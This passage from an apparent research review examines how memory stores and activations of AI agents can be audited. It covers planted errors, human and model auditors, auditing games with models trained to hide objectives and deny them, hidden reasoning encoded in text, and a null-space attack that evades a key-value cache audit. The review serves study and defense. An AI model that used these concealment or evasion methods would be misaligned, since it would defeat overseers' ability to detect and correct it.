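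One safeguard is to base planted entries on documented mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* traced 20 deliberate interpreting errors from scripted medical consultations in Spanish and English into the notes that two AI products wrote. The researchers modelled the errors on omissions, substitutions and additions described in earlier studies. The equivalent for agent memory would be a collection of entries that have caused trouble in real systems. Testing people on such a collection would reveal little about how well they find an attacker's entries, because an attacker chooses entries that reviewers are likely to miss.

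Waiting for natural errors can leave too few cases to measure detection. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a filter meant to catch AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact. It reports that in actual memory writes, nobody can measure how often the filter catches this failure where it is rare. Planting errors supplies the missing cases, but researchers must then assume that planted errors resemble natural ones.

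### Problems particular to text

The most obvious difficulty is the amount of text. One developer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues opened a coding agent's memory list and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of past runs. Another had a memory file of over 2,000 lines in a week-long trial, which was almost impossible to review in full. Ten of the 12 developers typically checked memory only when a result went wrong. Reading the hospital assistant's 40,000 notes would take 111 hours at ten seconds per note.

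An auditor who read every line would still miss errors that no single line reveals. For example, an agent can record its own suggestion as something the user agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that in the long-term memory of two agents, 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that users had never acknowledged appeared as confirmed information. An auditor who reads "The user has agreed to try amoxicillin" cannot tell from the sentence that the assistant proposed it and the user never replied.

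A note may also keep a conclusion and drop the evidence for it. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, gives the example of a memory that records a total of $55 without the items that produced it. The models Kwon tested could not recover the right total from such a note, even after someone told them where the mistake was. A human auditor with only the note could read it but could not check or correct the total.

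Some entries cause harm only in combination. Suppose one note is an instruction to treat the newest medication record as complete, and another, written months later, contains a new record with no section for allergies. Each note is reasonable, but an assistant that uses both may conclude that the patient has no allergies. Forty thousand notes form about 800 million pairs, so nobody can check them all. An experiment in which auditors see one entry at a time, such as a keep-or-delete review, cannot measure whether they notice these combinations. The experimenter would have to plant both entries and count a hit only if the auditor connects them.

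An auditor may also read a note one way while the model acts on it in another. A nurse might take "Allergy: resolved" to mean that someone has cleared up a query about the allergy, while the assistant proceeds as if the patient can now take penicillin. More worryingly, the model may use the text as a code. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained models to put information into their written reasoning that human readers could not understand, and the models performed better because of it. Under the right conditions, having another model paraphrase the text cut the hidden content to at most 3 bits per kilobyte. They trained for the effect deliberately and studied reasoning written while answering, not stored notes, but the same check would work on a memory. If a paraphrase that preserves the meaning for a person changes what the agent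 does, the original wording carried something that the person did not see.

### Model auditors as substitutes

A model could read all forty thousand notes in an afternoon, but it can replace human auditors in an experiment only if its judgements match theirs closely enough. Researchers often measure this match with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

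Kwon studied how often a memory would contain a small set of facts that someone could use to check the answer. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3, sorted real conversations into those with such a set of facts, those whose evidence was scattered, and those with no factual answer to correct. Two people, including Kwon, sorted a sample by the same rules. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) compared one author's judgments with those of Claude and GPT on a different task, deciding whether a retrieved memory would have been useful in a conversation.

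| Study | Two people | Person and model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon | 0.80 | 0.55 and 0.49 | 0.15 |
| *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* | – | 0.62 and 0.54 | 0.74 |

Kwon's two models agreed on only half of the 50 conversations they both sorted, while the two people agreed on 46 of 51. One model found a checkable source in 78% of ordinary chats and the other in 22%. Both models had passed a short qualifying test of six clear-cut examples, which did not reveal this problem. Kwon concludes that the categories are clear to people and that the models applied them unreliably. The evidence for that is fairly thin because it comes from 51 conversations, one of the two people wrote the study, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small model by current standards.

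In the other study, Claude and GPT agreed with each other more than either did with the person, and where the person disagreed with both, the models decided the majority vote. By majority vote, 3% to 12% of the memories in question were useful, depending on the size of the store, compared with 9% to 16% in the person's own judgment. Two models that agree may share a bias, so a second model is a weak check on the first.

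Models and people sometimes agree. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the finished code followed the memory entries that each participant wanted. Two researchers independently labelled 200 of the same items, with a kappa of 0.83, and then settled their differences. The model, which could compare each instruction with the code, agreed with the settled labels on 97.5% of the items. However, the agent had followed most entries, with average scores of about 90% or more in every group, so even a judge that always gave full marks would probably have agreed with many of the labels.

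Xu, Ding and colleagues show that such a match tends to be worse where people disagree with each other. Three researchers decided which of 15 sensitive categories, such as health or finances, applied to each of 1,300 messages, and the team then gave models the same task. On decisions where all three people agreed, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Where they split two to one, its hit rate was 89% and its false-alarm rate about 57%, measured against the majority. Unanimous decisions made up 93% of the total, so an overall average would mostly hide the difference. Even among the unanimous decisions, more than a third of the model's flags were wrong, because few of the messages belonged to any given category.

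Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual cases. *MemAudit* (2026), a test of whether assistants remember what users reveal, automatically sorts failures by cause. When people re-sorted a sample, they attributed 29 failures to memory, compared with 30 under the automatic labels. But among 30 cases that the software had labelled as memory failures, people could confirm in only 22 that the user had revealed the fact.

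A model auditor's criterion also depends heavily on its instructions. *One note in three* (2026) used models to review 565 clinical notes written by three commercial AI products. With the same model and evidence, changing the review instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Given one strict instruction, one model family flagged 54.8% of the sampled notes and another flagged 27.8%. To use a model in place of human auditors, an experimenter would therefore have to fix its instruction first, then give the model and a group of people the same planted and clean entries and compare their hits and false alarms item by item.

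## Finding planted content in vectors

An auditor can't skim a store of vectors for a suspicious entry, so a detection test on vectors needs a tool to interpret them. In most tests so far, experimenters planted the content in a model's weights, the tool interpreted activations, and the auditor was another model. The test that came closest to examining stored memory used key-value caches that one model passed to another.

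### Auditing games

The usual design is the auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and often trains it further to deny the behaviour when asked. A second team, which knows nothing about this training, examines the model with a set of tools and within a limit on time or effort. The second team reports what it thinks is wrong with the model, and a judge compares the report with what the first team planted. By repeating the game with different tools, researchers can measure how much each tool helps.

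Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced the game with human teams in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the target model was made. Researchers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. Some preferences were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the target model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

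Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams detected the hidden objective. Because there were only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A team also can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a model as the auditor because a model can start afresh each time. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess. In each game, the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses and won if a classifier judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour.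 It played 16 games for each combination of target and set of tools, nearly 12,000 in total.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts where the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the first words of the target's answer filled in | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
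| A vector added to the activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write varied inputs, without looking inside the target. The five tools that read or changed activations helped on some targets. They won 46.9% of games on average, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone.

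An auditor can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. One target had learned to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features from a learned dictionary, found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. With honesty steering, the auditor instead followed false leads, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

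Every target had a planted behaviour, so these percentages are hit rates with no matching false-alarm rates. With ten guesses, an auditor could also win 12 of the 56 games (21%) without looking at the target, by always including flattery, self-promotion and agreeing with mistaken users among its guesses. A fairer test would include some models with no planted behaviour and an auditor that has to guess without access to the target.

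A language model used as an auditor may also have memorised the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what the parts of small language models do, and compared its conclusions with published ones. The agent seemed to do about as well as human experts, but the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the six published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. The same could happen with any auditing game whose answers are public.

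The main limitation of AuditBench for memory auditing is that the content is planted in the model's weights, not in a memory store. Its readers looked for traces of that content in activations from 50 generic prompts. An auditor who wins has discovered how the model tends to behave, but may not be able to find one instruction in a saved vector.

### Adding an NLA to the auditor's tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model from the original game to a new auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the game. In some games, the auditor could use a natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions sometimes contain false claims. In others, it could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool for searching the audited model's training data, or a combination of these.

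To win, the auditor had to establish that the target knew its habits were documented biases of reward models, not just notice a habit such as the chocolate. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric. Two of the researchers had adjusted the rubric until Claude's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

Auditors with the NLA could win without seeing any training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of activations from the reply, and found that they described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The NLA also raised the win rate of auditors who could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't help either group of auditors.

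The NLA gave no benefit when the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. The auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. It did better with this smaller collection than with all the training data, because when it had all the data it mostly searched the later stages of training. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect a behaviour to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

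The result also depended on the layer. An NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias, while NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned particular habits. An auditor can try several layers of a running model, but a stored vector comes only from the layer the memory system saved.

This result is also harder to apply to memory because the NLA started as a copy of the target. Its weights had therefore absorbed the Oxford documents, even though its later training text did not include them. It sometimes named the study when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?", and the name could have come from the activation or from the NLA's weights. The source hardly matters in an audit of the target's weights, because the knowledge came from the target either way, but in an audit of a patient's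 stored vectors it would matter a great deal whether "penicillin" came from the vector or from the NLA.

### Substituted messages in a key-value cache

In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can detect when a model's statement contradicts the key-value cache it passes to another model. For example, a hospital assistant might read a patient's file and announce that amoxicillin is safe, then pass a second assistant a cache that contains a penicillin allergy. The cache in their test was a message between two models, not a long-term store, but a memory system might save the same kind of object.

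The experiments used synthetic puzzles. A sender, Qwen3-4B, received public information and a private fact about a team, then publicly committed to a route. A second copy of the model, the receiver, was given the public information and the sender's cache. To create a substitution, the experimenters replaced the cache with one from an almost identical puzzle with a different private fact, and left the public statement unchanged. Changing the fact shifted the probability of the receiver's target answer by 13.8 percentage points, so the receiver used what was in the cache.

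The audit first compresses the cache. It takes four of the model's 36 layers, averages the keys and values over each record in the sender's input, and keeps the last eight tokens separate. It then reduces each resulting vector from 2,048 numbers to 512. From the public statement and the public information, the audit works out the expected answers to a set of factual questions. A reader, a small transformer trained on 8,000 groups of such puzzles, looks at the compressed cache and gives a probability for each expected answer. The score for a cache $m$ and a public commitment $c$ is the average logarithm of these probabilities over $k$ questions:

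$$\Gamma(m,c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\hat{a}_i \mid f(m), q_i)$$

Here $f(m)$ is the compressed cache, $q_i$ is a question and $\hat{a}_i$ is the answer that the public statement implies. A low score suggests that the cache is inconsistent with the statement, and the audit raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold using only clean messages. They scored 1,000 of them and used the 50th lowest score as the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 10th lowest for a 1% rate. If a new clean message comes from the same source as the other 1,000, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling below the 5% threshold is at most 50 in 1,001, or just under 5%. This method, called conformal calibration, limits false alarms even if the reader is poor, but it doesn't guarantee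 that the audit will catch any particular share of substitutions. A usable 1% threshold requires at least 99 clean messages.

With 16 questions, the audit detected 93.1% of substitutions when its false-alarm rate was set to 5%, and 83.9% when it was set to 1%. The measured false-alarm rates were 5.07% and 0.93%.

| What the audit used | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The main reader | 93.1% | 83.9% |
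| An attention probe | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| A two-layer probe | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The questions without the cache | 4.3% | – |
| The public text alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two rows show that the evidence came from the cache, because an audit that could not see the cache caught no more substitutions than false alarms alone would have produced. The attention probe, a simpler reader that learns which parts of the cache to weigh most heavily, detected substitutions best, even though it answered only 71.0% of the questions about the private fact correctly, compared with 99.5% for the main reader. So a reader's accuracy on individual facts does not reliably predict how well it will detect a substitution.

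Asking about facts one by one was essential. When Wang and colleagues asked the main reader directly whether the cache matched the statement, it performed at about chance level. The audit caught 28.7% of substitutions with one factual question and 72.8% with four, probably because a single question often missed the fact that had changed.

The stricter threshold matters when substitutions are rare. Among 10,000 messages with 100 substitutions, the 1% setting would give about 84 correct alarms and 92 false ones. The 5% setting would catch nine more substitutions but raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be right.

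These excellent results came under favourable conditions. The reader had trained on thousands of similar puzzles, and the facts to ask about were known in advance. Rewording the questions lowered the main reader's accuracy on the private fact from 99.5% to 88.4%. On six groups of cases from HiddenBench, a separate set of problems, no reader identified more than half of the private values, and the audit caught no mismatches. HiddenBench supplied only 20 groups for calibration, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a check that the format works, not as a test of detection.

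The audit can only find contradictions, so if an attacker changed both the hospital's cache and its announcement to say that the patient had no allergy, the audit would miss the change. Nobody tested whether a person could do the audit using the reader's answers.

### Changes the auditor cannot see

An auditor who reads a simplified version of a vector will miss some changes to the original. For example, if an attacker adds some amount to the numbers at one token and subtracts the same amount at another token in the same record, the average that the auditor reads stays the same, but the receiving model still processes both altered tokens.

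Wang and colleagues prove the general result for linear compression, meaning any method that only adds up the original numbers with fixed weights. For such a method $f$, compressing a sum is the same as adding the compressed parts. If a change $\delta$ compresses to zero, then

$$f(m+\delta) = f(m) + f(\delta) = f(m)$$

The auditor's questions depend only on $f(m)$, so a change to $m$ that leaves $f(m)$ the same doesn't affect any answer or the final score. Such changes make up the null space of $f$, and asking more questions or training a better reader cannot reveal them.

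A cache of 200 tokens in this model contains about 14.7 million numbers. If the audit reduces the message to 20 segments and tokens in each of four layers, it uses only 40,960 numbers. More than 99% of the cache's independent directions are therefore invisible to the audit.

The proof doesn't show that invisible changes affect the receiver, so Wang and colleagues also attacked the system. Their attacker knew how the audit worked and could change each layer of the cache by up to 1% of its size. In 70.6% of cases, the receiver gave the attacker's chosen answer and the audit raised no alarm. This rate stayed between 69% and 72% when they varied the number of questions, kept part of the compression secret or let the audit read every layer.

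Reading the receiver's internal state after it had processed the cache reduced failures from 70% to 33% for changes in layers that the original audit did not read, and from 69% to 58% for changes in the null space. The 93.1% hit rate therefore applies to ordinary substitutions, and an attacker who knows the audit can evade it much more often. Wang and colleagues recommend combining this kind of audit with authentication, which checks whether anyone has altered the message since the sender produced it.

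### Readers that restate the input

A reader may find planted content just by recovering the text that produced the vector, which researchers call text inversion. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a training task in which the oracle receives an activation and predicts the text before or after it. An oracle trained this way could recover a few nearby words and answer a question from those.

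Whether restated input is a problem depends on what the auditor already has and what the reader is supposed to reveal. Recovering "allergic to penicillin" from a stored vector is a success if the auditor has only the vector, but it adds nothing if the auditor also has the conversation. If the reader is supposed to reveal what the model concluded, restated input can be mistaken for evidence about the model's thinking.

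In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of answering questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer from the original model's activations, and gave the ordinary model only the input text and the question. Both got an average of 64% right. With Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline got 68% and the trained reader 61%.

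Li and colleagues then trained another model to turn activations back into text. They gave the reconstructed text, errors included, to an ordinary model and asked it the same questions. It also got 64% right on average, so the reader could have succeeded just by recovering the text from the activations. When they tested readers that knew facts the target model did not, the readers often answered from their own knowledge. An auditor who relied on such an answer would wrongly conclude that the target knew the fact.

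These baselines show that the usual questions can't distinguish text inversion from deeper reading. To separate them, an experimenter needs vectors that differ where the text does not. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles scored at or near chance on three tasks in which nearby text could not help. A longer write-up, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes one of these tasks in detail. The researchers gave Qwen3 32B complete maths problems and versions with key information missing. They then found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning in both cases. The model's state should have differed between the two cases even though the words were the same.

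For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave both versions the same verdict. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, so its hit rate must have been between 57% and 61%. Its $d'$ was therefore close to 0, although the hit rate alone would have made it look somewhat useful. It never correctly named the missing information.

The researchers also ran the oracle without any activations, to see how much it could answer from its own weights. On topics censored in China, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. They recommend this check for all tests of oracles. The equivalent for a vector memory would be to give the reader a blank vector, or one from another patient, and see whether it still reports an allergy.

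The same oracles did better in a test where researchers added a vector for the concept "pirate" directly to the activations at increasing strengths. At a low strength, the model's text was almost identical to its normal output. The oracle detected the change, but a model that read only the text did not. This small demonstration shows that an oracle can detect a planted concept before it is visible in the text, but it tested only one concept, so it doesn't provide a general hit rate.

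Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale evidence against text inversion as a complete explanation in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained three copies of each of four models to hint at a secret word without saying it, using "moon" for one copy, "ship" for another and "snow" for the third. They then gave the copies the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words, and applied an NLA trained on the original model. The descriptions named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same and the NLA had never seen the copies, the difference must have come from the activations.

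An auditor should count how often a word appears instead of accepting one mention. If a wrong word had an independent 2.8% chance of appearing in each description, there would be a 94% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 descriptions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test in which the original model's activations were subtracted from those of the altered copy and the difference was described in words. This revealed the secret word for most copies. The paper gives both the share of single descriptions that named the word and the share of vectors for which at least one of four descriptions did. The second score is higher because it allows four attempts, and without clean models for comparison it's hard to know how many wrong words would also pass.

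Torrielli and colleagues found a clearer false-alarm problem when they looked for attacks hidden in prompts. In one collection, positions inside a planted instruction produced a relevant description 13 to 66 times as often as positions outside it. In another, where the prompt told the model to protect an access code, 68% to 86% of all positions produced a description that counted as relevant. A description could count as relevant when the model was only obeying its prompt, so a relevant description was weak evidence of an attack. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the descriptions, and no person reviewed its labels.

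### A fault nobody had planted

Human auditors used an NLA to investigate a real fault during Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

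They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all of them, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

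Unlike the faults planted in auditing games, this one arose by accident. The auditors did not know the answer in advance, and the training data confirmed their suspicion independently of the NLA. The case is therefore good evidence that a reader can lead people to a real problem. But it can't provide a hit rate, because nobody knows how many other faults the auditors missed, or a false-alarm rate, because the report does not include the number of leads that turned out to be wrong. No second team worked without the NLA, so it is also unclear how much the NLA helped. Someone who noticed the pattern of languages might have thought of translation errors anyway.

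In another case from the same tests, the conclusion depended on how the reader interpreted the output. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Some NLA descriptions referred to deception, which could have led an auditor to conclude that the model was planning to lie. These references appeared only at the reported answer, not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate method for tracing the causes of the output supported part of their account by showing that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's result.

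Sometimes the experimenter can change a hidden state without knowing exactly what it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, so they made test prompts more realistic and expected signs of suspicion to become less common. In all eleven sets of prompts, the NLA's descriptions showed the same amount of suspicion or less, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance. This supports using the NLA to compare conditions, but it doesn't provide a hit rate.

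They also checked for false alarms in ordinary coding conversations by reading descriptions at 50 random positions in each conversation and flagging it if any description mentioned a test. This flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing tests. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the same method found suspicion less often than simply reading the model's own words. The model had stated its suspicion in a small part of a long answer, and the random sample often missed it.

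The same problem would affect an overseer who can read only part of a large vector memory. In Torrielli and colleagues' experiments, choosing positions by their place in the conversation worked much better than choosing at random. On the secret-word models, an auditor who read 5% of positions chosen this way kept 95.8% of the success rate achieved by reading all of them, compared with 59.4% when the 5% was chosen at random. The method relies on markers that show where each message begins and ends, which a grid of soft tokens lacks.

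## Recovering stored text from vectors and from summaries

A reconstruction test covers the whole stored text, while a detection test covers only the content that experimenters thought to plant. In the experiments below, software reconstructed the text, and nobody tested whether a person could tell from the result what the memory held.

### Guessing a text from its embedding

Much of this research concerns retrieval embeddings, the vectors that a memory system uses to find the right note. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method called vec2text. It looks for the text $\hat{x}$ whose embedding is most similar to the stored embedding $e$:

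$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Here $\phi$ is the embedding model. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so vec2text makes a guess and repeatedly corrects it. One trained model takes the stored embedding and writes the first guess, which is then embedded with $\phi$. A second trained model takes the stored embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the text of the guess, and writes a better guess. This correction loop runs for up to 50 rounds. The strongest version keeps several candidates in each round and continues from those whose embeddings are closest to the stored one.

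In one example, the target was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess described an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess had the right profession and year but the wrong day and town, and its similarity was 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact, with a similarity of 1.00. An auditor who doesn't have the original can also check a reconstruction by embedding it and comparing the result with the stored vector, but a reconstruction with a similarity of 0.99 can still have the wrong date of birth.

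Vec2text depends on repeatedly embedding its own guesses. After 50 rounds without the search over several candidates, it recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, while a version that never embedded its guesses recovered 4.2%. With the search, vec2text recovered 92.0% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, an open retrieval model. It recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens from an OpenAI model's embeddings, but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens.

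### What the scores count

The 8.0% figure is an exact-match score, the share of texts reconstructed without any difference. The same reconstructions scored 84 out of 100 on token F1, which counts the tokens that two texts share, in any order. Other overlap scores take order into account. BLEU counts shared runs of one to four tokens and penalises a text that is too short, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced, compares vectors for the tokens in context, so a synonym can raise the score. Token accuracy is the share of positions where the reader produces the right token. An experimenter can also choose some facts in advance and count how many the reconstruction contains.

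Suppose a memory holds this 20-word note: "After the clinic visit in early March, the doctor wrote that the patient should not take penicillin or amoxicillin again." The reader returns the same sentence without the word "not". Treating each word as a token and ignoring punctuation, the scores are:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% |
| Token accuracy | 70% |
| Token F1 | 97% |
| ROUGE-L | 97% |
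| BLEU | 86% |
| Chosen fact: which drugs the note names | 100% |
| Chosen fact: whether the patient may take them | 0% |

The overlap scores are very high, yet an auditor who relied on the reconstruction would believe that the patient can take penicillin. Token accuracy falls to 70%, but only because the missing word shifts every later word out of position. Losing the harmless word "early" instead would lower it to 25%. Exact match catches the error, but it would also give zero for a missing comma. Comparing meanings with BERTScore may not help either. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier studies in which BERTScore and similar measures stayed high when one sentence negated the other. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports a related problem in machine translation, where word-matching scores barely penalise a missing negation.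 Only the last row isolates the error, because someone chose that question beforehand.

Exact match can also understate how much a reader recovers. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names replacing the patients' real ones. It recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. That is alarming for privacy but less useful to an auditor who wants the clinical details, because vec2text did worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic".

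### Length, subject and effort

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment with the original trained models and recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages. For OpenAI embeddings, they could not get the model that Morris and colleagues had trained for 32-token texts, so they used one trained for up to 128 tokens. Exact recovery of 32-token texts fell from the original 60.9% to 4.8%. Both studies used embeddings from the same OpenAI model, so the fall reflects the model used to recover the text, not a loss of information in the vectors.

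They also tried to recover leaked passwords. On easy ones such as "josue12", two readers, each paired with its own embedding model, had token F1 scores of 37 and 36, but one recovered no passwords exactly and the other recovered 36%. A partly correct password is of little use, so exact match is the better score here.

Storage format also affects how well text can be recovered. Rounding each number in the embeddings to 8 bits left retrieval quality on one dataset unchanged but cut the reconstruction's BLEU score from 59.1 to 19.0. The model that reconstructed the text had trained on unrounded embeddings, and a model trained on rounded embeddings might do better. Adding random noise also blocked vec2text with little loss of retrieval quality, but Morris and colleagues note that a model trained on noisy embeddings might do better too.

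More recent commercial embeddings are also partly reversible. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new vec2text readers and tested them on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capital letters, they recovered 47.4% of health questions and instructions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Texts of similar length can therefore differ widely in how easy they are to recover. The health prompts often followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a reader could complete using patterns learned in training. Elaasar and Lopes ran no test with a missing or shuffled embedding, so their results don't show how much of the 47.4% came from the vectors.

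Their reader recovered only 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from vectors made by GTR-base, the same model used for the original 92.0% result. It had trained on a different collection of web text and used at most five rounds of correction, without the search over several candidates. BERTScore for those passages was still 87.4. In one of their illustrative pairs, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as a question about its symptoms and treatment, which is close in meaning but a different request.

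Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, in which a language model proposes sentences and the software learns as it goes how to compare them with the target embedding. Zero2Text needs no collection of matched texts and embeddings, only the ability to query the embedding model, which an overseer of a memory system would normally have.

### Memory built to be reversible

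Some newer vector memories, unlike retrieval embeddings, are designed to be turned back into text. *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) adds a new token to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only that token's vector until the model writes out a chosen text when given the token. It trains a separate token for each text.

In the main tests, Llama 3.1 8B rebuilt all 60 passages, which averaged between 23 and 237 tokens depending on the collection. Token accuracy can be misleading, however. For example, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B averaged 89% accuracy on Spanish-language passages from a Uruguayan university's website but rebuilt only 3 of 20 perfectly. Sastre and Rosá measured accuracy by giving the model the correct preceding text at every step, even after it got a token wrong, whereas in real use it would continue from its own mistake. Supplying the correct text also lets the model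 get many tokens right from its general knowledge of language, so its accuracy should be compared with that of the same model without the stored vector.

*NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder that turns a passage into 15 vectors, each covering 16 tokens (240 in total), and a decoder that turns them back into text. Once trained, it needs no separate optimisation for each note. Training starts with the decoder, which learns to copy ordinary text. The decoder is then frozen and vectors replace the passage one block at a time, so the encoder has to produce vectors the decoder can already use. These vectors are a true stored memory, unlike most of the activations that researchers have tested readers on.

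On a set of simulated long conversations, the decoded text had a token F1 of 96% and a BLEU of 91%. Storing the vectors at 4 bits per number made almost no difference. The order of the vectors also partly follows the order of the text. When the researchers changed a name or other detail in one sentence of an eight-sentence paragraph, the vectors at the corresponding position changed most. An auditor might therefore be able to locate a particular sentence in the vectors as well as decode the whole text.

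NextMem's reconstructions got worse as the text got longer across three versions of a description of an invented woman, Alice. It reproduced the 91-word version almost perfectly. In the 190-word version, it changed Los Angeles to San Francisco and a cat to a bunny. The 263-word version, which was over the length limit, ended by saying that Alice was severely allergic to roasted peanuts, but the reconstruction ended with "She has no dietary restrictions." It also had many other errors, such as replacing Alice's Tesla with a Mercedes. The false sentence about her diet reads as smoothly as the correct ones, and nothing in it shows that the original fact was lost and replaced.

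### What injectivity guarantees

Errors like this might suggest that language models discard much of what they read. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, in one sense, they do not. An injective function never gives two different inputs the same output. Let $\mathbf{r}(s; \theta_T)$ be the final vector that a model computes at the last token of a prompt $s$, where $\theta_T$ stands for the model's weights after $T$ steps of training. The theorem states that, with probability one,

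$$s \neq s' \implies \mathbf{r}(s; \theta_T) \neq \mathbf{r}(s'; \theta_T)$$

It applies to standard models that generate text from left to right, start from random weights and train by gradient descent for a finite number of steps.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. The model's operations are smooth enough that this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random choice has zero probability of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that gradient descent cannot move randomly chosen weights into that set. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several real models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

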